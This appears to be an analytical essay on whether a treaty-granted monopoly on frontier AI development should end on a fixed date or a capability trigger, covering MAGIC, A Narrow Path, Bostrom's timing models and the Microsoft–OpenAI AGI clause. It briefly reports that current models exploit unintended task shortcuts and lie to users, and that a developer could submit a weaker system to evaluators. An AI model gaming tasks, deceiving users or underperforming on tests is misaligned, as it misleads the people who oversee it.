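# Fixed dates or capability triggers: how long an exclusive right to develop frontier AI should last

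## What an exclusive right to develop frontier AI is, and how its end can be set

An exclusive right to develop frontier AI would allow one body to build the most capable general-purpose AI models and ban everyone else from building them. A handful of companies now compete to develop these models, and no government or treaty has given any of them a monopoly. People who fear that this competition could end in catastrophe have proposed such a right, usually for an international consortium that states would found by treaty.

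Whoever grants the right also has to decide when it ends. A treaty can set a date, or it can tie the end to a finding about AI, for example that developers now know how to build advanced systems safely. The date may arrive before anyone has that knowledge, or long afterwards, and whoever makes the finding may distort it.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one institution, MAGIC, be the only one in the world permitted to train advanced AI models above a certain size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, although each document on the subject defines the threshold differently. MAGIC would operate in one heavily guarded facility, or possibly in a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, and its member states would share the scientific and economic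 returns.

The ban on other developers would depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Hausenloy and colleagues suggest making any training run above 10^24 FLOP illegal outside MAGIC. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines most AI developers rent, to block such runs, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could carry on as before.

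Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a second, lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs without forbidding them. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a stricter rule between the two thresholds, where companies could train models only if they gave a regulator positive evidence of safety. The right would be exclusive only above the upper threshold.

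### Why a single developer

Hausenloy and colleagues argue for exclusivity because they think auditing an AI system once it exists, as some governance schemes do, is too late. In their view, a system might improve rapidly during training, so someone has to watch the training and be able to abort it. They think this calls for constant, centralised oversight, and conclude that development must move into one facility while everyone else stops.

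Another reason for an exclusive right is that a developer without rivals can make its systems safer without falling behind. Methods that improve safety may also make a system less capable or slower to build, a drawback known as the "safety tax", so a company that uses them can lose ground to one that does not. Miotti expects the global limit on compute to protect MAGIC's researchers from this pressure by keeping them out of a race.

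Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more modest version of the argument in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It wants at least a short-term monopoly, so that the developer can slow down while AI systems are rapidly improving AI itself. Forethought argues that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. A single developer would also find it easier to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

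All of this depends on the ban holding, because a secret competitor would put the consortium back in a race. Proponents also concede drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central project. Forethought, comparing an international project with regulated private companies, lists concentration and abuse of power among the international project's drawbacks. Other advocates of a slowdown don't propose a single developer. Under the plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, within a verified agreement between the world's major powers.

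### How long MAGIC's monopoly would last

Hausenloy and colleagues set no end date for the monopoly, no review date and no condition under which others could resume development. Their closest provision is a rule that MAGIC itself would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones, then move slowly to more capable ones. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. This rule applies only to MAGIC and does not lift the ban on everyone else. Miotti would likewise let MAGIC develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that they can do so safely, but gives no matching rule for outsiders. The 2023 proposal deliberately leaves out legislative detail, so these terms may be missing only because the work is unfinished.

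A MAGIC treaty without an end clause would normally run until every member agreed to stop, and a member that profited from the monopoly could refuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties begin and end. Under the convention, a treaty with no termination clause ends when all the parties consent. A single party may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, with a narrow exception for unforeseen fundamental changes.

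### Four ways to set an end

A fixed term ends on a calendar date, whatever has happened by then. For example, states could give a consortium the exclusive right to develop frontier AI for twenty years. The plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) for the same length of time.

An indexed term ends when a measured quantity, the index, reaches a stated value or when a stated condition is met. That value or condition is the trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt of this kind, to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

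A whichever-comes-first clause sets both a date and a trigger, and the right ends at the earlier of the two. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim arrangement no later than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever is sooner.

Another option is to set a fixed period and write the conditions during it. Finke recommends five years, during which a new organisation would specify when states may relax their limits on AI.

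Scher and colleagues describe a halt with no exclusive developer, and Finke has in mind a general cap on training compute. Their ways of ending a restriction also apply to an exclusive right, but the incentives are not entirely the same, because a consortium has something to lose when its right ends.

A fixed term avoids the need to measure AI capabilities, but the drafter has to guess how long the right should last. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. Even a drafter who trusts the early dates cannot tell from them how long the term should be, because they forecast what AI will be able to do and don't estimate when safety research will be finished.

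### Scope and end are separate jobs

In a treaty, an index can set the scope of the exclusive right, meaning which training runs are reserved for the consortium, or when the right ends. MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 FLOP sets only the scope, so a run above it is reserved whether it happens today or in thirty years. Forethought's draft sets scope and end separately. Training above 10^27 FLOP needs the project's approval, while the arrival of AGI or the year 2045 determines when the interim arrangement must end.

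A threshold that sets the scope of the right can still be used to end it, because the threshold can be moved. Finke observes that raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement, since it would no longer cover any training run that anyone could afford. Lowering the limit widens the right to cover more runs. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to lower its threshold over time, as developers learn to get more out of less compute.

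A fixed compute threshold could also deprive the exclusive right of most of its effect, even if the right never expires. Models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable each year, so outsiders who stay below 10^24 FLOP would build better and better systems.

It therefore matters who controls the threshold. In Miotti's version, MAGIC itself sets and updates it, though the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changes. He recognises that a threshold set too high would let others build AGI outside the consortium, and that one set too low would delay harmless work (his text swaps "too high" and "too low", apparently by a slip). He does not discuss the fact that the body setting the threshold would also be the only one permitted to work above it.

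### What each index measures

Training compute is an input, and it is practical to measure because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. But it is a poor guide to how good the finished model is. In 2023 Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. Two years later Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier at the time, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

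A benchmark measures the ability of AI systems by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a benchmark "saturated" when models score close to 100 per cent. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software, scores went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so a treaty drafter who wants a trigger well above present ability needs a different test.

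One alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It has no natural maximum, but measuring it requires long enough tasks. METR, a research organisation that runs such tests, found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

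An alignment milestone is agreed evidence that advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It measures safety, which has no accepted unit. The candidates Finke sketches include a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output, and a test in which well-motivated attackers try to extract such output and fail. In one trial of the second kind that he reports, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. The trial concerned misuse, which is only one part of safety, but a treaty body that had relied on the 3,000 hours of testing would have recorded a pass on that criterion.

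A developer can reach one index without reaching another. It can use a vast amount of compute on a mediocre model, or match an older model's ability with much less. Capable models can also be unsafe. Scher and colleagues point out that current models, especially reasoning models, exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Researchers might also prove a small, tightly limited system safe long before they can do the same for a frontier model. Several of Finke's candidate safety milestones therefore in effect include a benchmark, since they count only if the model also performs above a given level of ability.

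When a compute or benchmark trigger fires, AI has probably become more powerful, and the danger that justified the exclusive right may have just arrived. If safety research has not kept pace, the treaty then opens frontier development to everyone at a very bad time. An alignment milestone, if accurate, is reached when the reason for the exclusive right has gone, but it may never be reached.

### Early expiry, late expiry and who measures

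The right expires too early if it ends before others can develop AI safely. That mistake endangers everyone, including people in countries that never built or regulated frontier AI, because the gravest risk that Finke and Scher and colleagues have in mind is to all of humanity. A right that outlasts the reason for it harms the developers and countries shut out of the work, and anyone who would have gained from what they might have built. Consortium members lose less from late expiry because they share the returns, and some may prefer the monopoly to continue.

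Ending an exclusive right too late seems safer than ending it too early, as long as states are still able to lift the ban, because they cannot undo an extinction. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single signatory, and a consortium that alone possessed AGI might be hard to dissolve.

Interested parties will push on a trigger from both directions. Finke expects companies with a commercial stake to work hard to satisfy a condition regardless of its intent, and notes that other actors may spend resources to keep an agreement in force after safe development has become possible. So who does the measuring matters about as much as which index they use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic accepts that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who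 oversees it. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objected that the company had answered none of these questions.

Forethought would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived. Finke would let a new organisation draft the conditions but require the parties to agree to them, so that an overcautious or careless body could not decide alone. Under either arrangement, outsiders can estimate compute from chip shipments and electricity use, but they need the models to test ability or safety, and the exclusive right would leave the consortium with the only frontier models. To keep its right, the consortium could restrict access or submit a weaker system than its best, and the committee would have no rival developer's model to compare it with.

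## A fixed term of twenty years: A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Its lead author, Andrea Miotti, had helped write the MAGIC proposal the year before. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which compares several plans for restricting AI, summarises the *A Narrow Path* plan as immediate action by national governments combined with an international treaty.

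The MAGIC proposal left the length of its monopoly open. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and his co-authors, sets a term of twenty years, but for a ban on superintelligence that covers everyone, including the international laboratory that the plan would set up. A treaty drafter who used twenty years as the term of an exclusive right would be applying the number to a different purpose.

### The three phases

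The plan starts with a phase called Safety, in which governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan, lists the main measures in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), on his blog dw2. Governments would prohibit AI systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems that improve other AIs at machine speed. Developers would have to justify a system's safety before deploying it, and would need licences for training, computing power and applications. In a separate brief, ControlAI proposes that a regulator could withdraw a developer's licences for breaking such prohibitions, delete its systems and pursue it under criminal law.

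In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), Miotti explained why he would cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. A developer who wanted to cheat would have to smuggle in more chips, and would still need years to train a much larger model. Inspectors could calculate this delay in advance, as they do for a country that might try to build a nuclear weapon.

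He told the Future of Life Institute that, because compute is only a proxy for capability, the licensing rules would also include a comparison with human remote workers. If a system outperformed them, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed the compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. This comparison is in effect a capability benchmark, but it determines only which systems the rules cover.

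The second phase, Stability, is meant to keep rivalry between states from undermining the ban. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that countries enforced the safety conditions. In the last phase, Flourishing, researchers would develop "transformative" AI, which would be powerful enough to change the economy but short of superintelligence and under human control.

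That last phase depends on a science that does not exist yet. Miotti compares the present state of AI to the study of heat before anyone had a thermometer. Developers can predict that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better, but not which abilities it will have. He wants researchers to develop a "metrology" of intelligence, a way of measuring it, so that they can tell how powerful a system will be before they train it. An indexed term would need much the same measurements. One argument for starting with a fixed number of years is that nobody can yet write a reliable capability trigger, and a fixed term would give researchers time to learn how.

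### GUARD, the joint laboratory

The research body in the plan is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti compares it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies were allowed to do, under the kind of security that states use for military secrets. Once it had proved a system safe, it would share the benefits with the countries that had signed the treaty. Miotti presents this partly as an inducement to sign, since a country that gave up its own frontier research would get a share in the joint work.

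GUARD would have a near-exclusive right to develop AI above the limits on private companies, but the ban on superintelligence would still apply to it, as it would to everyone. The twenty-year term applies only to the ban, and a treaty could end either the ban or GUARD's right without ending the other. If only the ban lapsed, GUARD alone could attempt superintelligence, whereas if both lapsed together, every developer could try at once.

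Wood discusses a similar choice, between restricting superintelligence to one global body and pausing it everywhere until someone knows how to make it safe. He would start with a pause and switch to a single developer if the science of intelligence went well. The exclusive right would then begin on a condition, a possibility the MAGIC proposal didn't consider. As Wood describes it, the case for a single body is that a pause can't last, because hardware and software will improve until rogue groups can build superintelligence themselves, so it would be better for a carefully chosen team to get there first. He replies that even a careful team might lose control of what it built. He also thinks a pause could last longer than its critics expect, since narrow AI tools would help inspectors and fewer people would want to build a dangerous system once they understood it.

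### Where the number comes from

The interviewer asked Miotti why he chose twenty years rather than five or fifty. He called the number "essentially a forcing function". Policy proposals are often vague, and setting a number makes drafters ask whether the measures together would prevent superintelligence for that long. If not, the measures are too weak.

This is a good reason to have some number, but it does not favour twenty over fifteen or thirty. Miotti bases the length on how slowly governments work. States would have to pass laws, found international institutions, reach a global agreement and build the scientific foundations for safe AI. He thinks all this could take less than twenty years if governments hurried, but he allows for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. He says some people find twenty years too long, while those who know how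 institutions get built tend to suspect it is too short.

None of this is an estimate of when AI will be safe. Miotti also speaks of "at least" twenty years, which makes the number a minimum for how long the ban should last. Miotti agreed when the interviewer suggested that the world should in principle wait for as long as the problems take to solve, and that twenty years gave people something to coalesce around. A fixed term would turn this minimum into a maximum unless the parties agreed to extend it.

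There has been little outside scrutiny of whether the measures would hold for twenty years. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces an entry from a June 2025 hackathon in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T looked for weaknesses in the plan's policies. He found vague definitions and too few incentives for states to join, and concluded that even with his own corrections the plan could not guarantee twenty years. The entry is a short piece from a weekend event, but it applies Miotti's own test.

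### Twenty years against the forecasts

*A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years. Miotti took the lower figure from people in the field, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had recently suggested three years or slightly more. The upper figure allows for the possibility that training bigger models stops working and progress has to come from better algorithms. Counted from 2024, the range is 2027 to 2039. A twenty-year ban starting in 2024 would end in 2044, five to seventeen years after developers could otherwise have built superintelligence.

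Other forecasts give very different dates, partly because they define the event differently. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to pass much harder tests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) in 2047.

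A ban that began in 2026 would end in 2046. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, it would still have almost fourteen years to run when general AI arrived. If the institute's experts are right, it would expire before general AI arrived, so it would have prevented nothing and would no longer protect anyone when the danger came. States can avoid this by starting the term later, but then they need to agree on when AI has become dangerous enough, which again requires an index.

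Forecasts also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2022 survey had given 2060. When respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions are similar, yet the 2023 answers are almost seventy years apart. A drafter who had based a term on the 2022 survey would have seen the forecast move thirteen or forty-eight years earlier within a year, depending on the question used.

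Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, has since put forward a plan with his colleagues. He told Axios that development should happen over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Like Miotti's twenty years, this describes how much time society needs and isn't derived from a forecast of safety research. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt without an end date because a pause of, say, five years might not be enough.

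### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe after 5, 15 or 40 years, with equal probability. Each year the exclusive right continues after that discovery does one unit of harm, while ending it before the discovery does 100 units in total.

| Length of term | AI safe after 5 years | AI safe after 15 years | AI safe after 40 years | Expected cost |
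|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.67 |
| 15 years | 10 | 0 | 100 | 36.67 |
| 20 years | 15 | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 years | 35 | 25 | 0 | 20 |

The expected loss is the average of the three outcomes. It is 40 units for a 20-year term and 20 for a 40-year term, so the longer term is better even though it is too long in two of the three cases. The 20-year term also does slightly worse than the 15-year one, but only because there are just three possible dates and the extra five years never prevent an early expiry.

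If an index has a chance *q* of ending the right too soon and otherwise ends it on time, its expected loss is 100*q*. This is lower than the expected loss of the 40-year term if *q* is below 20 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how bad early expiry is. If early expiry causes a loss of only 10 units, the best fixed terms are 5 and 15 years, each with an expected loss of 6.67, compared with 20 for the 40-year term. The index then has an expected loss of 10*q*, so it beats every fixed term even if it fires too soon in almost two cases out of three. The 40-year term is the best fixed term only if early expiry is worse than 50 years of waiting.

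People who fear extinction would put the harm from early expiry far higher than 100 units. If it is 1,000, the loss from the 40-year term is still 20, and an index has to fire wrongly less than 2 per cent of the time to do better. So those who most fear early expiry should be the most suspicious of a trigger that somebody could manipulate, provided that they can get a date late enough to be safe. Such a date exists in the example because AI is assumed to be safe after 40 years at most. Without that assumption, a fixed term of any length carries some risk of expiring too early.

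The example also assumes that the index never fires late. A trigger might never fire, because the condition is too strict or the consortium prevents it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the right continues for a century after AI has become safe. This adds 10 units to the expected loss from the index, so *q* must now be below 10 per cent for the index to beat the 40-year term.

The calculation also leaves out states' ability to renew a term or cut it short, and the effect the length of the right could have on the pace of safety research, for instance if the consortium relaxes because it has decades left. Counting each year of late expiry as one unit of harm is also crude, since a year in which a monopolist abuses its power could do much more harm than a year in which outsiders only miss some business.

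### Bostrom on the cost of delay

How many years of waiting are justified to avoid one early expiry depends on how much harm the waiting does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that it does a great deal, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might save most of them. He compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise be fatal.

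His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

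The acceptable risk depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. People would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and by the same calculation the acceptable risk falls to about 33 per cent. That is still far more than most people would accept from any other technology.

To decide when to launch, Bostrom weighs deaths during the wait against the safety gained by waiting. He assumes a constant death rate before the launch, a much lower one after it, and a risk of catastrophe that declines as safety research advances. In his model, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting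 achieves little. In one extreme case, with a very high risk and almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom's first set of numbers allows a rough check of the twenty-year term. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, so about 39 per cent of the people alive today would die during a twenty-year wait. Even a wait that removed the risk entirely would raise average life expectancy only if the risk of launching today were above about 38 per cent. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should reject a twenty-year ban. The same calculation supports the ban for Miotti, who believes that superintelligence built now would kill everyone.

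Other assumptions lengthen or shorten the delay. If people care less about distant years, the huge gain in lifespan counts for less and it makes sense to wait longer. If they value each extra year of life less than the one before, they should also be more cautious. A better quality of life after the launch usually favours a shorter delay. A cure for ageing before superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, perhaps fifty years, because most people would live to see the end of it.

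Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady rate. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers have the actual system to study, fast progress for about a year after that, and diminishing returns later. On this view, the most useful pause comes after developers build AGI but before they deploy it, and often lasts months or a few years. Most of a twenty-year ban on building the system would fall in the less productive period before researchers have it to study.

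#### Evidence instead of a date

One of Bostrom's models is relevant to the choice between a date and a trigger. In this model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the new system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at the start. Safety researchers gradually reduce the risk, and they test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five.

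These tests pick out the worst systems but are poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still improve the expected outcome, because the decision-maker can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay does not allow. Bostrom concludes that once tests can provide such evidence, there is no single best date, and what matters is a policy for responding to the evidence.

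This is an argument for giving an exclusive right an indexed term. The model allows for noisy tests but leaves out the main difficulty with such a term, which is that a consortium and the companies waiting outside it would both try to influence the tests. Bostrom himself warns that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

#### Objections

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction destroys far more than eight billion lives, and the harm from a delay of several decades is small in comparison. He acknowledges this and notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be right on that view if they reduce the risk of extinction. He leaves a fuller analysis for later work. The two results do not contradict each other, but a government has to decide whose lives to count before it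 can use either.

The comparison with surgery also has a weakness, because a patient consents to an operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests diverge, since the old and the sick gain from an early launch and the young can wait. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would on balance favour an earlier date. Even if an earlier date would be good for them, that doesn't settle who has the right to choose it.

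Bostrom's model also fits a general ban better than an exclusive right. Under a ban, nobody gets the medicines until it ends. A consortium could develop superintelligence and share the medicines while its right was still running, in which case a late expiry would not cause the deaths he counts. It would cause them if the consortium were slow or kept the benefits for its members.

### The case for a date

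A calendar date has the advantage that everyone can check it. No committee has to judge an AI system, so neither the consortium nor its would-be competitors can move the date by manipulating a test.

A fixed date also limits the power of whoever holds the right. The right lapses unless the parties agree to renew it, so members who want more time have to persuade the others, and no single member can prolong the monopoly by a veto. This helps guard against a danger Bostrom mentions, that a pause governments present as brief could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The protection is strongest early on, before the consortium becomes too powerful for the other members to dissolve.

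A fixed date also has a drawback, which is that everyone can prepare for the end of the exclusive right. Bostrom points out that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it lifts. If the treaty set a date, companies could buy chips and hire researchers in advance, and all of them would start on the first permitted day. The consortium, knowing that it was about to lose its lead, might hurry to deploy its most powerful system in the final year. States could reduce these risks by raising the compute limit in steps over several years before the end, although each step would need its own date or trigger.

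## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, Microsoft held rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when OpenAI built AGI. This was a commercial contract between two American companies, but its term was indexed to capability and in force, with billions of dollars depending on the trigger. The companies rewrote it several times. By the end of April 2026, they had either dropped the most valuable terms that depended on AGI or replaced them with fixed dates.

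Microsoft's rights were narrower than the exclusive right that a consortium would hold. They covered the use and sale of what OpenAI built, and left other companies free to build frontier AI. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a revised agreement under which Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that the earlier contract had stopped Microsoft itself from doing so (OpenAI, 2025).

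### The original clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud computing provider, through Azure. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, so the deal excluded AGI. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would be void once OpenAI achieved AGI. Exclusive rights to the technology would then revert to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

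The trigger therefore had the opposite effect to the one in a treaty. The treaty's trigger ends a consortium's exclusive right so that more developers may build frontier AI, whereas this one would end Microsoft's rights and leave OpenAI in sole control of its most powerful system. OpenAI had started as a non-profit with the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and the clause kept a commercial partner from controlling AGI.

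The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a court case over OpenAI's future. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter has almost the same wording. The 2019 announcement instead describes AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. An AI system might meet that description and still do most paid jobs badly.

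Reuters points out that the contract's definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, and that the economic value of many jobs is hard to establish. It also questions whether anyone could measure the system's performance before companies used it, or while legal and ethical objections slowed its use. Researchers at Google complained in 2023 that the definition wasn't concrete and that it was hard to observe whether a system met it.

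### The reported profit test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The report, which Willison quotes, relies on documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and these put the total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to the earlier definition. If so, a system would have to pass both tests.

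Profit is easier to measure than whether a system outperforms people at most kinds of work. But the reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, so someone would still have to judge a forecast. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competition, so a company could eventually earn $100 billion with a mediocre system, or never earn it with a brilliant one if rivals sold something similar cheaply. At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

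The profit test was clearly attractive to Microsoft, because its rights would last until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full. GeekWire reported testimony in the Musk case about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. If the $100 billion included that sum, most of the profit required by the test was Microsoft's own return.

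A footnote in the memo also showed the maximum return rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, $92 billion becomes about $191 billion after four years. If the definition of AGI followed the maximum return, the amount needed to meet it would have risen each year, whether or not OpenAI's models improved.

It is also unclear how much the clause excluded. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which, taken literally, would include AGI.

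### Who wanted an early declaration

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). It had good reasons to decide early, because a declaration would free its technology from Microsoft's licence and end Microsoft's share of its revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20 per cent.

Microsoft gained from delay for the same reasons, and was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Willison quotes the finance columnist Matt Levine's 2023 satirical account of such a declaration, in which OpenAI pays its investors their capped return and carries on without them.

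Microsoft's rights were still in force in October 2025, so OpenAI had not used its power to declare AGI. Declaring it when few people believed it had been reached would have antagonised OpenAI's main investor and probably led to a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still use the threat of a declaration to win concessions on other matters, and Fortune describes the power as possible leverage for changing Microsoft's rights. Whoever controlled the trigger in a treaty could bargain in the same way.

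The heads of the two companies described AGI in ways that suited their positions. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking". He proposed that the real test be 10 per cent growth in the world economy, which Reuters calls improbable. Altman's loose description would mean that the clause's condition had already been met, while Nadella's test might never be met. Both men may have been sincere, and Altman's remark was not a declaration under the contract.

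Altman had also called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. The Decoder notes that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher, but said they would define what this meant when the time came. Deferring the definition may be sensible in running a laboratory, but in a contract or treaty it would let the developer choose the test after seeing what its system could do.

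### The revision of October 2025

OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Microsoft supported the change as part of a new agreement between them. Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum in September, and the companies reached a final agreement less than seven weeks later. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion. The agreement also set different end points for Microsoft's rights.

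Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the announcement did not describe. This was the largest change to the clause, because a declaration of AGI could no longer cancel the licence.

The licence would still be exclusive until OpenAI built AGI. Until then, Microsoft would also remain the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified that it had built AGI, but the companies agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

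The companies agreed that Microsoft's access to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research IP included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research. It did not include model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft could keep using.

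The date in this clause protected OpenAI, because Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's methods after 2030 even if the panel never agreed that a system was AGI. The revenue share had no such limit, so without that agreement OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft indefinitely.

Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI, but until AGI was declared, any models it built for this purpose using OpenAI's IP had to stay within compute thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Like Forethought's draft treaty, the agreement used compute to set the scope of the restriction but not to decide when it ended.

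### What the panel changed

Once the expert panel was in place, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity on its own, because the panel had to verify its declaration of AGI. This addressed Microsoft's reported fear of a premature declaration. Microsoft also had less to lose if the panel got it wrong, since the main licence would continue through 2032 regardless.

The announced terms provided no remedy for a late declaration of AGI and gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process, so OpenAI could delay as long as it liked. It usually had no reason to delay, because it stood to gain from AGI. The compute limits on Microsoft gave it a small reason, since they would lapse once OpenAI declared AGI.

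It was also hard to tell how independent the panel would be. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the two companies would appoint the experts themselves and had not said who they were or what criteria they would use. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. Experts can judge whether a system passes an agreed test, but this panel might also have had to choose the test, and so decide how long OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft.

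### From AGI to dates in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said the October terms still stood. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only cloud provider for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged.

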